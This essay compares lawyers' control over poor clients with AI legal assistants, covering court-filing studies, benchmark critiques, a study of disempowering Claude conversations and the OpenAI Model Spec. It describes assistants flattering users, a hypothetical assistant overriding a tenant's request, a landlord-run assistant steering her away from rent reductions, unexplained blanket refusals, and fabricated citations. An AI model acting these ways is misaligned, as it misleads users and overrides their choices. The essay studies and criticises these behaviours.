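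The insults don't prove that these lawyers dominated their clients, because a lawyer can sneer at a client and still follow his instructions. The pressure to plead guilty is more serious. Some of it may have been sound advice, since English courts give shorter sentences to people who plead guilty, and clients need to know that. But Newman points out that the lawyers also had a financial reason to finish cases early, because criminal legal aid increasingly depended on case volume. He doesn't count how many clients gave in to the pressure.

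The lawyers Newman studied were bitter about their pay and status, and particularly about plumbers who charged more for a call-out than they did. Drawing on Freud and Jung, Newman suggests that they took this resentment out on their clients while believing in their own good intentions. He admits this is speculative, but he rejects the obvious explanation, that they were lying to him. Part of his explanation doesn't depend on psychoanalysis. The lawyers admired clients in the abstract when they had time to reflect, but resented the ones they had to deal with on a busy day.

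Since people usually behave better when someone is watching, Newman's observations are more convincing than his interviews. The observations also make it harder to rely on studies like Southworth's, in which Chicago lawyers described their own conduct. They suggest that teaching lawyers to believe in client-centered practice won't be enough, because the lawyers Newman studied already said they believed in it. Newman wants better pay, continuing ethical training and regular monitoring. He and a practicing lawyer have also started an undergraduate course that reminds students that their clients are human beings, but he reports no results from it.

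### Recorded advice in Utah

Most people with family law cases in the United States now represent themselves, and some get a short free consultation first. In *Drinking from a Firehose* (2016), Smith analyzed 2009 recordings from a Salt Lake City clinic that offers such consultations. Most of the clinic's clients lived below the poverty line.

Smith recorded 63 consultations and chose four with experienced family lawyers for close study. She thought these four were generally successful, so they show the clinic near its best. Even so, the lawyers started giving advice within about five and a half minutes in all four, and after only 42 seconds in one.

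This caused trouble for a client called Polly, who wanted a protective order against her lifted. Her lawyer told her to argue that the order wasn't needed. Then, while he was looking up her case, she mentioned that she had spent a year in jail for violating it. This made the argument much weaker, but he didn't ask more about it or change his advice. Polly hadn't seen her children for years, and Smith thinks that contact with them may have been what she really wanted. The lawyer eventually told her that she could ask for changes to her divorce terms, but he hadn't begun by asking why she wanted the order lifted.

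Another client, Vic, objected to paying his child's private school fees, and two lawyers told him he shouldn't have to. They didn't change their opinion after his girlfriend explained that the school was a preschool that served as day care, which probably made the fees harder to avoid.

Bellow had complained about this habit of defining a client's problem before finding out what it is. But these lawyers were volunteers, and the consultations lasted 16 to 33 minutes, so heavy caseloads can't be the whole explanation. Smith thinks they wanted to share everything they knew. The lawyer in the shortest consultation always asked questions before she advised, and she gave the advice that best fitted her client's situation. Her client wanted a stepparent adoption and had no urgent dispute, which made this easier. Still, this one example suggests that listening first doesn't always take longer.

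In the four consultations, the lawyers mostly explained the one procedure the client needed to follow. They mentioned alternatives, such as hiring a lawyer for part of the case, but never organized the conversation the way Binder and Price recommended, by comparing the consequences of two or more options.

Clients liked the clinic anyway. As they left, 81 percent said it had been very helpful and 93 percent said their adviser had listened very well. Three of the four clients Smith studied closely, including at least one of Polly and Vic, filled in the survey, and all three rated the consultation very helpful. As Feldman and Wilson's study suggested, satisfaction like this is weak evidence that clients got the right advice.

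The Utah lawyers were better at giving honest advice and leaving the decision to the client. Smith analyzed transcripts of 36 lawyer-client consultations for *Law Talk in a Brief Advice Clinic* (2021). In one, a woman wanted an emergency court order because she feared that her grandson's mother would take him. The lawyer said that judges almost never grant such orders and that he didn't think she would get one. He explained how to ask for one anyway and told her she could do what she wanted.

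This is close to the approach Binder had reached by 2001, in which the client can hear the lawyer's opinion and still decide for herself. But the woman would file the papers herself, so the lawyer had no easy way to overrule her. Clients of this clinic kept control partly because no lawyer ran their cases.

### An asylum office in Los Angeles

In *Frustration and fidelity*, Catherine Crooke (2024) studied lawyers who were already trying to do much of what client-centered and rebellious writers recommended. From February 2020 to October 2021, she volunteered at what she calls Defend Asylum, a Los Angeles nonprofit that represents asylum seekers. The lawyers wanted to teach clients about their cases and involve them in decisions, but Crooke found that immigration procedure often hindered them.

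One of the lawyers, Liz, was planning a federal appeal for a client who had lost an asylum case. She could ask the court right away to block the deportation, but judges had become more likely to refuse. Some lawyers now waited until officials tried to deport a client and then filed an emergency request. Liz disliked this approach because the client would live in constant fear, and because Liz herself might be ill on the day she needed to file. She explained the options and their risks, and asked the client to decide by the end of the week.

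The conversation was about as client-centered as Binder and Price could want, but the client was choosing between two ways of trying to avoid deportation and depended on Liz to carry out either one. Crooke argues that clients' participation in this system is mostly a way to limit harm, and a better conversation between lawyer and client doesn't change that.

The asylum system also weakened the case for teaching clients to do things themselves. Another lawyer, Carrie, had held sessions on legal rights for people waiting in Tijuana, Mexico, and then saw them detained for long periods after they entered the United States. She decided that the next group needed help with requests to enter the country more than lessons. When the government was late with receipts for work permit applications, a lawyer named Layla spent time on the phone finding out why. Few of the office's clients had the English,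 the time or the inside knowledge to do this.

The office followed something like Wexler's rule where it could. Its social worker spent hours role-playing with clients so they could deal with the Social Security Administration themselves. The rule depends on clients being able to use what they learn, which is difficult when the procedure keeps changing.

Layla also prepared two applications for a man stranded at the border, although she expected both to fail. She hoped that having something under way would help him cope. This was kind, but it respected his autonomy only if he knew how poor his chances were.

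Crooke worked mostly with Liz and Layla, and she left clients out of her study to protect their confidentiality. Her evidence therefore shows how lawyers saw their clients' participation. White had believed she was giving Mrs. G. a choice, so we should be cautious about assuming that Liz's client felt free to choose.

### Remedies

None of these four researchers compared clients of client-centered or rebellious lawyers with similar clients of traditional lawyers. Their studies can show where things go wrong between lawyers and clients, but not which approach gives clients more control or better results.

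One modest remedy is to change how an office takes in new clients. The Salt Lake City clinic gave each client a form that asked what had happened and how the clinic could help. In *Listen Up* (2017), Smith examined four consultations in which law students used these forms. One woman had written that her husband had taken their children and wouldn't give them back, but the student focused on the divorce procedure. In three of the four consultations, the student lost sight of the client's main concern or redefined it.

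A form can therefore record what a client wants without making anyone act on it. The adviser could take about a minute at the end to read the form aloud and ask whether they had dealt with what the client wrote. A longer intake can put people off, however. One person seeking help from Crooke's asylum office went elsewhere because he found its selection process exhausting.

In participatory defense, the family and neighbors of someone accused of a crime learn about the case together, help with it and press the lawyer to do more. Clair spoke to a representative of an organization that held weekly meetings for this purpose in Roxbury, a mostly Black, low-income part of Boston. The organization wanted to push lawyers "to work harder and be more zealous," but Clair does not report any results.

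Participatory defense could help. Someone who had been through the courts might have warned Gregory not to mail his motion to the judge. Relatives could collect the letters and treatment records that Don had seen help other people. In Utah, Vic's girlfriend told the lawyers what kind of school it was. But a client who brings another person into a meeting with a lawyer can lose the legal protection that keeps the conversation private, as Smith notes, and this is particularly dangerous in a criminal case. The lawyers and judges in Clair's study also reacted badly to defendants who made demands, and might react the same way to their families.

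A 2024 proposal for critical counseling would have public defenders talk openly with clients about the injustice of the system. Many of the defendants Clair studied already believed that courts treated Black and white people differently. They may think a lawyer who avoids the subject is naive or on the other side.

An older study, recounted by Smith, is a reason for caution. Austin Sarat and William Felstiner recorded 115 meetings between divorce lawyers and clients in the 1980s. The lawyers often told clients that judges were careless and that the rules meant little. Sarat and Felstiner concluded that such talk made clients cynical about the law and more dependent on lawyers with inside knowledge.

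Public defenders could avoid this if they told clients about the system's faults in a way that helped them decide. A lawyer might say that a particular judge rarely excludes police evidence, explain what a motion could still achieve, and ask whether the client wants to try. Kevin's lawyer was also frank about the judge, but he refused to file the motions Kevin asked for, saying that she would never grant them.

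## AI assistants used by people without lawyers, 2023 to 2026

Almost everyone in these studies had a lawyer, sometimes for only twenty minutes. Many people with legal problems have no lawyer, but they can now ask an AI assistant, a program that answers questions in ordinary language and can draft a letter or court paper in seconds. The best known, ChatGPT, was released on November 30, 2022. Several researchers have since looked for the effects of such assistants in court records, which show who filed a lawsuit but not what advice they got beforehand.

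### More people suing without a lawyer

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts from fiscal year 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoner petitions. ("Pro se" means representing oneself in court.) Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33 percent of these cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94 percent afterward, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Their filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly. The self-represented share was almost flat before the release, then climbed by about three percentage points a year, which would fit people gradually adopting a new tool.

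Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found nearly the same rise, from a long-term average of 11 percent to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. The rise was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to write a well-organized account of what happened. They found almost no rise in patent or securities fraud cases.

Both studies also looked for signs of AI in the complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI overuses, and a varied vocabulary. Because some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, Cohen-Sasson adjusted for them and estimated that 13.9 percent of later complaints written without a court form looked AI-drafted. Shah and Levy ran a random sample of 1,600 federal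 complaints through a commercial AI detector. The detector flagged only one complaint from before ChatGPT, 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026.

### Whether AI caused the rise

These figures don't show that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to it at about the same time, so there is no similar group without it for comparison. Shah and Levy say they found a pattern that is hard to explain unless AI played some part, but they have not identified a causal effect.

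Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the increase, which it says began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay their credit card bills can't afford a lawyer. Federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people were also pulling back. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, which may have left people to sue for themselves. The response also warns that AI detectors can wrongly flag the writing of people whose first language isn't English and can miss AI text that someone has paraphrased.

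The debt explanation is only partly convincing. People who fall behind on their debts usually end up as defendants, and Cohen-Sasson counted plaintiffs. Debt could still matter if it left people with good claims unable to afford a lawyer. The retreat of federal agencies fits the large jump in 2025 but not the growth before it.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to make up for the lack of a comparison group by using prisoners, who seldom have access to a chatbot. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation among other litigants rose 6.6 percentage points more than in prisoner petitions, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. This makes it less likely that something affecting both groups, such as a change in how courts handle filings, caused the rise. But prisoners are also largely cut off from credit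 cards and mortgages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from those of debt or weaker consumer protection. AI probably contributed to the rise, but nobody has shown how much. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

### Whether people obtained more

It is also unclear whether the people who filed these cases gained anything. Among complaints written without a form after ChatGPT's release, those that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-drafted had a median of about 6 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the rest. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4 percent of the cases that reached a clear judgment, compared with 8.4 percent for the others, but the first figure is three wins in 47 cases, so the difference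 may be due to chance. Many recent cases are still pending, and those that end quickly may not be typical.

Shah and Levy saw little change in the quality of self-represented litigants' cases, though Georgetown Law reads their data as showing slightly fewer losses and more settlements. Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is still "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win.

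The higher dismissal rate doesn't prove that AI hurt anyone's case. Cohen-Sasson suggests that an assistant may produce legal-sounding prose without the specific facts that federal judges require. People may also be filing weaker cases because drafting has become easy, or because the assistant agreed that they had been wronged. This tendency to agree with and flatter users is called sycophancy.

If weaker cases are the explanation, the success rate could fall even while more people win. Suppose 100 people a year file without lawyers and 8 of them win. An assistant then enables 50 more people to file, and 2 of them win. The success rate falls from 8 percent to under 7 percent, although two more people have won and the original 100 have done no worse. The other 48 new plaintiffs have spent months on a lawsuit and perhaps paid the $405 federal filing fee. Whether the assistant helped them depends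 partly on whether it told them how poor their chances were.

Most of the new plaintiffs were probably not poor. Federal courts let people who can't afford the filing fee ask for a waiver, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with waivers fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Because total filings grew by more than half, the number of people with waivers probably still rose by about 30 percent, but most of the growth came from people who paid. Self-representation became less common in Social Security cases, which often concern the kind of benefits legal aid clients claim.

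The landlord of the tenant with the broken heat would sue her in a state or local court, not a federal one. State and local courts handle more than 90 percent of civil cases. Shah and Levy expect AI to have had a larger effect there because the rules are simpler, but they did not measure it.

### Tests that assume a lawyer is asking

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to test AI on law, are weak evidence of how well it serves people without lawyers. Someone with legal training has already picked out the relevant facts in each question and put them in order, so a benchmark measures what AI can do for a lawyer. Lou and Shin call this the upper bound of its performance. They think access to justice depends on the lower bound, which is how well AI does when a layperson tells the story.

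A benchmark question about our tenant might be whether she has a defense to eviction if she told her landlord in writing that the heat had failed, withheld two months' rent and then received an eviction notice. The tenant might instead type that she is behind on the rent, that her landlord has never liked her and that her mother lives downstairs, and ask how to get more time. She doesn't mention the heat because she doesn't know it matters. An assistant that would answer the benchmark question perfectly might write her a polite letter asking for an extra month, which is what Bellow's hurried lawyer got her.

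A good lawyer would ask the tenant why she stopped paying, but AI models often don't ask for missing information. Lou and Shin cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that models given requests with necessary information missing filled the gap with an assumption 41.1 percent of the time. They also cite Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that extra training in reasoning made models 24 percent worse on average at declining to answer questions that had no good answer. If this applies to legal questions, the same training could raise a model's benchmark scores while making it less safe for the tenant.

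Laypeople's accounts differ from lawyers'. In a 2022 experiment that Lou and Shin describe, Toy-Cronin and colleagues had laypeople and lawyers write claims from the same facts for a mock online court. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the laypeople's claims lower overall, though some laypeople did well and some lawyers did badly.

Lou and Shin's own test is much weaker evidence. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark built on law school exams and gave them to three small OpenAI models, all well behind the best available in 2026. They then added typing errors or placed the questions among sentences describing beautiful scenery. The models generally gave fewer correct answers, and their ranking changed. But few people make a typing error in every second word, as in the harshest version, and clients who digress don't usually describe scenery.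 Lou and Shin present the test as a demonstration of how to study the problem and draw no firm conclusions from it.

Messier questions would still leave out decisions that depend on what the client wants, because each benchmark question has a correct answer. Whether the tenant should accept money to leave depends on how much she wants to stay near her mother. An adviser most needs to know about her remark about her mother, but a lawyer writing a benchmark would delete it, and Lou and Shin treat a rambling story as a degraded version of a lawyer's question.

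### Clients who have already asked ChatGPT

People who have lawyers also consult AI. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and an investigator from a public defender's office. One of them described clients who come in with things they got from ChatGPT, and said that "we have to try to talk them out of that."

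The study doesn't report how often this happens or whether the advice was wrong, and the researchers talked to lawyers, not clients. Like the Boston defendants who taught themselves some law, a client who brings a ChatGPT printout may be badly misinformed or may have a good question that his lawyer should answer. "Talking him out of it" could mean that the lawyer explained the problem carefully or brushed him off.

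A client can't easily tell good AI advice from bad. Cheong and colleagues cite a tracker that by April 2026 had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified made-up citations. Self-represented litigants were involved in 803 and lawyers in 509. These are only the incidents courts noticed, but they show that even lawyers, who know how to look up a case, sometimes don't check their citations.

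Asking an assistant can also be dangerous for someone facing charges. Cheong and colleagues warn that information stored by an AI company may lack the legal protection given to conversations with a lawyer, so prosecutors might obtain it with a search warrant. A defendant who tells ChatGPT what really happened to get help with his defense may be creating evidence that could be used against him.

The defenders were more hopeful about using AI themselves, although most had not yet done so at work. Nearly all wanted help with evidence such as hours of police video. One used ChatGPT to rewrite a dense account of grand jury procedure in plain language. The new version tells the client that he may testify but that his lawyers recommend he doesn't, and Binder likewise came to favor giving clients the lawyer's opinion along with their options. If AI saved a defender two hours of watching video, she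 could spend that time talking with clients, or her office could give her more cases.

### An assistant run by legal aid

Some legal aid organizations now offer assistants of their own. According to WFDD, a public radio station, Legal Aid of North Carolina, whose helpline receives about 400,000 contacts a year, has one on its website. Visitors ask the Legal Information Assistant, or LIA, questions in everyday language, and it directs them to information already on the site. It does not give advice about a person's own case.

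Legal Aid of North Carolina is LIA's operator, meaning it deploys the assistant and sets its instructions. The organization's chief innovation officer, Scheree Gilchrist, led the research behind LIA. She said that people who are in a crisis or have trouble reading struggle to find what they need in dense text. WFDD's report does not mention clients having any say in what LIA may tell them.

The limit on advice makes some mistakes less likely. LIA can't promise the tenant that she will win or sign a settlement for her. But if she asks about getting more time to pay, it may send her to a page on payment plans, and she may never see the one on broken heating. The operator influences her choice by deciding which pages exist and which questions lead to them, much as a lawyer does by deciding which options to list first. Even if she finds both pages, she has to work out how they apply to her, which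 is where she most needs help. The organization hopes that LIA will eventually guide people to its online application and connect them with attorneys, which would help her more if an attorney had time to take her case.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The court studies can't show what people and assistants say to each other. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer by analyzing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and summarized the conversations.

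The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. An assistant would distort the tenant's beliefs if it assured her that no judge would evict her, when her chances are about even. It would distort her value judgments if it told her that standing up to her landlord matters more than a quiet life, and she accepted this though it isn't what she really values. It would distort her actions if it wrote a furious letter that she sent unchanged and later regretted.

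A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential," meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these results. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for help with computer code. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe for beliefs, values and actions. For example, a conversation counted as severe for beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

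The researchers checked these ratings against human ones, and more than 95 percent were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because if a person rated a conversation mild, Claude's rating would pass if it was none, mild or moderate.

Anthropic published a summary of the study with these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
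|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 3 percent of conversations about legal and government topics. It was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent in the paper and 9.5 percent in Anthropic's chart. The rate was about 5 or 6 percent for health and for society and culture, and under 1 percent for software.

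Claude seldom pushed these users toward anything. They asked it what to do or had it write a message for them, and usually accepted what it gave them. Some of Shdaimah's legal aid clients also wanted someone else to take charge, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard deferring to an adviser as harmful in itself. A tenant who has already decided to stay and fight loses nothing by having Claude write her letter. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a user had thought the matter over first.

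Users also tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often judging by the regret they expressed. Ratings stayed high when users seemed to have acted on false beliefs. A tenant who wrongly believes that no judge would evict her can stay pleased with her assistant until she learns otherwise at the hearing. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, but the pattern, like Feldman and Wilson's study of lawyers, is a reason to distrust satisfaction as a measure of good advice.

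This matters because developers still train assistants partly on human ratings, alongside written rules that may cover users' autonomy. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people will prefer, using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. The model did not strongly favor such replies, but it did not screen them out either.

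The study measures the potential for harm and provides much less evidence of actual harm. About 1 conversation in 2,000 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,500 contained signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit her values. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. Anthropic, the chatbot's developer, also employs two of the four researchers and supplied the conversations, which its models rated.

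Sharma and colleagues didn't sort users by income or education, so they can't say whether poor people are more at risk. They found severe signs of vulnerability in about 1 conversation in 300, and more potential for disempowerment where users were more vulnerable. Their definition of vulnerability includes people who are losing their homes or have run out of money, but also a wealthy person whose husband has just died.

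### Whether poorer users get worse help

An assistant might give poorer or less educated users worse answers. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which AI models recommended harsher sentences, including the death penalty, for speakers of African American English. Those models were judging people rather than advising them, but the research shows that a model can respond to the way someone speaks. Lou and Shin's work on typing errors suggests another way this could happen. If mistakes in a question make a wrong answer more likely, people who find writing difficult will get worse advice from the same assistant.

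Researchers could test this directly by collecting questions about the same eviction from tenants with different amounts of schooling, giving an assistant the questions as the tenants worded them, and having housing lawyers compare the answers. Neither Cheong and colleagues nor Lou and Shin did this. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* that the European Union's AI Act requires testing and risk assessment before an AI tool for judges goes on the market, but does not classify a tool that gives legal advice to citizens as high-risk.

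Finding out whether AI help leaves tenants or benefit claimants better off would require offering it to some of them at random and following everyone's cases. None of the three studies of federal filings did this, and the Claude study didn't follow users after their conversations ended. In 2013, Greiner and colleagues published a randomized study of limited legal help from lawyers in a Massachusetts court, so such trials are possible. Researchers testing an assistant could ask tenants at the start what they most wanted, since some may want to leave, and then record who kept their homes and who got what they had asked for.

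## What the two correctives suggest for AI assistants

Until someone runs such a trial, anyone designing an assistant for tenants or benefit claimants has to reason from what we know about lawyers. The argument has four steps:

1. A lawyer can decide for a poor client without ordering her to do anything, by choosing which problem to work on and which options to mention.
2. This is easiest when the client has nowhere else to go and doesn't know what the lawyer has left out.
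3. Some people who ask AI assistants for help are in the same position, and the replies they get also settle which problem receives attention and which options they see.
4. What client-centered and rebellious writers recommended to lawyers may therefore help these people too.

Bellow, Bell and White gave evidence for the first two steps. The other two are arguments by analogy. Binder, Price and López were not writing about software, and none of the studies of assistants tested their advice.

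### One request and four replies

Denise, a cashier, is a month behind on her $1,000 rent because her employer cut her hours. She asks an AI assistant for a polite letter to her landlord requesting three more weeks to pay. She adds that she doesn't want to annoy him, because she has already been nagging him about the hot water, which has been off for three months.

Suppose a judge where Denise lives can take 20 percent off the rent for each month without hot water if the tenant complained in writing. She complained by text message, so she may have a $600 claim to set against the $1,000 she owes. But her lease ends in two months, and her landlord doesn't have to renew it.

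A regnant assistant would take over. It might reply, "Don't ask him for more time. He is breaking the law. I've written a formal demand for repairs instead, which tells him you won't pay until the hot water is back." Denise doesn't get the letter she wanted. If she sends this one because it sounds expert, she may lose her home in two months over a $600 claim.

A strictly neutral assistant would leave everything to her: "You could ask for more time, raise the hot water, do both, or do nothing. Here are the advantages and disadvantages of each. The choice is yours." If she asked what it would do, it would decline to answer. She would still have no letter, and she would now have a decision she doesn't know how to make. The order of the list may steer her anyway, as Ellmann warned about lawyers.

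A client-centered assistant would write the letter and then add something like: "Before you send it, you should know that a judge might take about $600 off what you owe because of the hot water. I've left out any statement that you owe the full $1,000, in case you want to raise this later. Raising it now could annoy your landlord. When does your lease end, and how much do you want to stay?" This takes her a minute to read and may give her a new worry. If the assistant is wrong about the law, it could also lead her into a pointless quarrel.

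A rebellious assistant would also write the letter, but ask about other people and give its opinion: "Do your neighbors have hot water? If they don't, your landlord may find it harder to ignore a letter from several of you. I'd talk to one you trust before sending anything, but you know better than I do how he reacts. I can also show you how to report this to the housing inspector yourself." If Denise follows this advice, she might get the hot water back for the whole building. She would also spend an evening knocking on doors while her rent is overdue, and her landlord might hear about it.

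The client-centered reply seems the best way to start with a stranger, because it does the least damage if the assistant has misjudged her. Denise has her letter and knows about the $600, and she can ignore the rest if she only wanted the letter. The reply could also include the rebellious assistant's question about the neighbors, which would add only a line, as long as the letter doesn't depend on her answer.

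### Deference and flattery

In the client-centered reply, the assistant defers to Denise about what she wants, but it would not defer to her about the law. If she had written that no judge would evict a tenant who has no hot water, the assistant would tell her that this is wrong and that she could lose her home. A flattering assistant would agree with her and might help her write a defiant letter.

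Researchers could test an assistant for this difference by sending it pairs of messages. In one pair, Denise says in the first message that she cares most about staying in her home, and in the second that she cares most about money. The assistant's suggestions should change, because they depend on her aims. In the other pair, her aims are the same, but she sounds much more certain in the second message that she is safe from eviction. The assistant's account of the law should stay the same.

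An assistant can also fail Denise without flattering her. If it wrote only the polite letter, it would follow her instruction exactly, but she would never learn about the $600.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, takes a similar position. It compares a model to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything. The model may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect her final decision.

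An assistant's manner doesn't reliably show whether it leaves decisions to the user. Dinerstein preferred the term "client decisionmaking" to "client-centered decisionmaking" because a lawyer could, in theory, take a client-centered approach and still be paternalistic. Software can easily produce warm sentences, so Denise can learn even less from an assistant's tone than a client can from a lawyer's.

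### Why an assistant might override a user

Lack of time gave legal aid lawyers a reason to decide for their clients. An assistant doesn't have that problem, because it can discuss the hot water with Denise all evening without turning anyone away.

Money still matters, however, because a company can ration quality even if it doesn't need to ration time. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, it described the model as its flagship for complex work and left out people on the free plan, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A tenant who can't pay her rent is unlikely to be paying for the better model, so she would probably lose out if it is also better at detecting problems like the hot water.

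Denise can also leave an assistant more easily than most legal aid clients can leave a lawyer, because she can close the window and ask another one the same question. But this helps only if she suspects that something is missing from the reply, and she has no reason to suspect that when the reply is a polite letter that does what she asked.

An assistant usually knows much less about a person than a lawyer does. White could see that Mrs. G. felt pushed into her hearing, though she went ahead. An assistant knows only what Denise types, and she didn't mention her lease. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation."

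The obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask users what they want. OpenAI wants its models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, but also to avoid unnecessary ones by assuming that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. That assumption makes sense for someone who wants a recipe, but it is a bad guide for Denise, because whether she should mention the hot water depends on how much she wants to stay in this particular apartment.

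The largest difference between lawyers and assistants may be scale. At the caseloads Pye recorded, a lawyer who never asks about repairs can fail perhaps 1,700 clients a year, but other lawyers in the same city make different mistakes. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If one in 100,000 of them asked for a letter like Denise's in a given week, and the assistant never mentioned repairs, 8,000 tenants would get the same incomplete help.

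A single change by the company can also affect everyone at once. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time one of its models spent reasoning on two settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake, it also shortened the reasoning time on the setting for people who wanted the model to think longest, and it did not fully restore that time until February 4. People who chose that setting for a hard problem in those weeks got less reasoning than they expected.

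But improvements spread just as fast. Law schools have to teach client-centered counseling to each new class. If an AI company found a reliable way to make its model mention repairs to tenants like Denise, all of them could benefit the same day.

### When the landlord runs the assistant

The assistant Denise uses may belong to someone whose interests conflict with hers. For example, her landlord's management company might put one on its website for tenants and instruct it to help them pay their rent and not to discuss rent reductions or legal claims. If Denise asks for three more weeks, the assistant could truthfully reply that it can set up a payment plan straight away, and she might agree to pay the full $1,000 in installments.

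Under OpenAI's rules, the management company's instructions outrank hers. OpenAI's "chain of command" puts its own fixed rules first, then instructions from operators, which it calls developers, then those from users. OpenAI recognizes that users may not know an operator's instructions and that users and operators may have different goals.

It gives operators broad latitude on the assumption that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market." This is reasonable for a recipe app, since a cook who finds it too limited can download another. But Denise did not choose her apartment for its website, and she can't easily move to get a better website. A benefits office has no competitors. Kieslich and colleagues point out that people in a legal dispute may also have no choice about dealing with an AI system.

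OpenAI illustrates the operator's authority with a store called Acme, which tells its assistant not to bring up other stores. If a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant should say no and offer to describe similar Acme products. This does little harm, because shoppers know that other stores exist and that Acme wants their money. But Denise may not know that rent reductions exist. If the landlord's assistant doesn't mention them, she may conclude that she has to put up with cold water.

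Other rules partly protect her. A model that can't follow an instruction should normally say so, and it shouldn't quietly apply an operator's instructions in a way that misleads the user, though OpenAI makes an exception for instructions marked confidential. For instance, if an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should explain that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometers.

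By the same reasoning, if Denise asks about rent reductions, an assistant should tell her that it can't discuss them. But the example only covers users who know what to ask for, and Denise asked for more time without knowing to ask about a reduction.

It would help if the assistant told Denise its limits before she relied on it: "I'm run by your landlord's management company. I can help with payments, but I can't advise you about repairs or your rights as a tenant. A legal aid office or tenants' group can." The company could still decide what its assistant does, but it could no longer benefit from Denise's belief that the assistant had told her everything relevant. Bell at least told the Leake County parents that his organization would not bring the case they wanted.

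### Refusals without an explanation

The same refusal hurts some people much more than others. An operator worried about being sued might have its assistant decline all legal questions with a curt "I can't help with that." An executive who gets this reply can call his lawyer, but Denise probably doesn't have one. According to Lou and Shin, 98 percent of tenants in New York eviction proceedings had no lawyer in 2013.

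Suppose that 100 executives and 100 tenants each have a claim worth $600, and the assistant refuses to discuss the claims with any of them. If 90 of the executives but only 10 of the tenants find out about their claims elsewhere, the refusal costs the executives an average of $60 each and the tenants an average of $540. An operator that treats everyone identically can therefore do most of its harm to the people with the fewest alternatives.

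An explanation is also worth more to the tenants. Without one, Denise can't tell whether the assistant is unable to discuss her claim, whether she has broken a rule by asking, or whether she has no claim. If the assistant explains that it isn't allowed to discuss legal claims and names an office that can, she knows that she may still have a claim. If this raised the number of tenants who found an answer from 10 to 40 out of 100, the average cost would fall to $360.

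A redirection can be worse than a refusal because it looks like help. If the landlord's assistant had refused to talk about late rent, Denise would have kept looking for advice. The payment plan solved the problem she had asked about, so she stopped looking.

### OpenAI's rules beside the two correctives

OpenAI's rules on everyday personal decisions closely resemble client-centered counseling. In one example, a user who is no longer sure she likes her boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI wants the model to begin, "Only you can decide what's right for you," and then ask when her feelings changed. Binder and Price told lawyers to deflect in much the same way when a client asked what the lawyer would do.

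Another example is closer to what Binder had come to recommend by 2001. A user who is short of money asks about upgrading from ChatGPT's free plan. OpenAI wants the model to compare the plans and tell him that the free one may be enough for the simple tasks he has described. The model bases its opinion on the user's needs, even though OpenAI would make more money if he upgraded.

The two examples suggest dividing decisions by what they depend on. Choosing a plan depends on a few facts the user has already given, while leaving a partner depends on feelings that only the user can assess. Denise's letter involves both, since an assistant can work out that her claim may be worth $600, but only she can judge how much she would risk for it.

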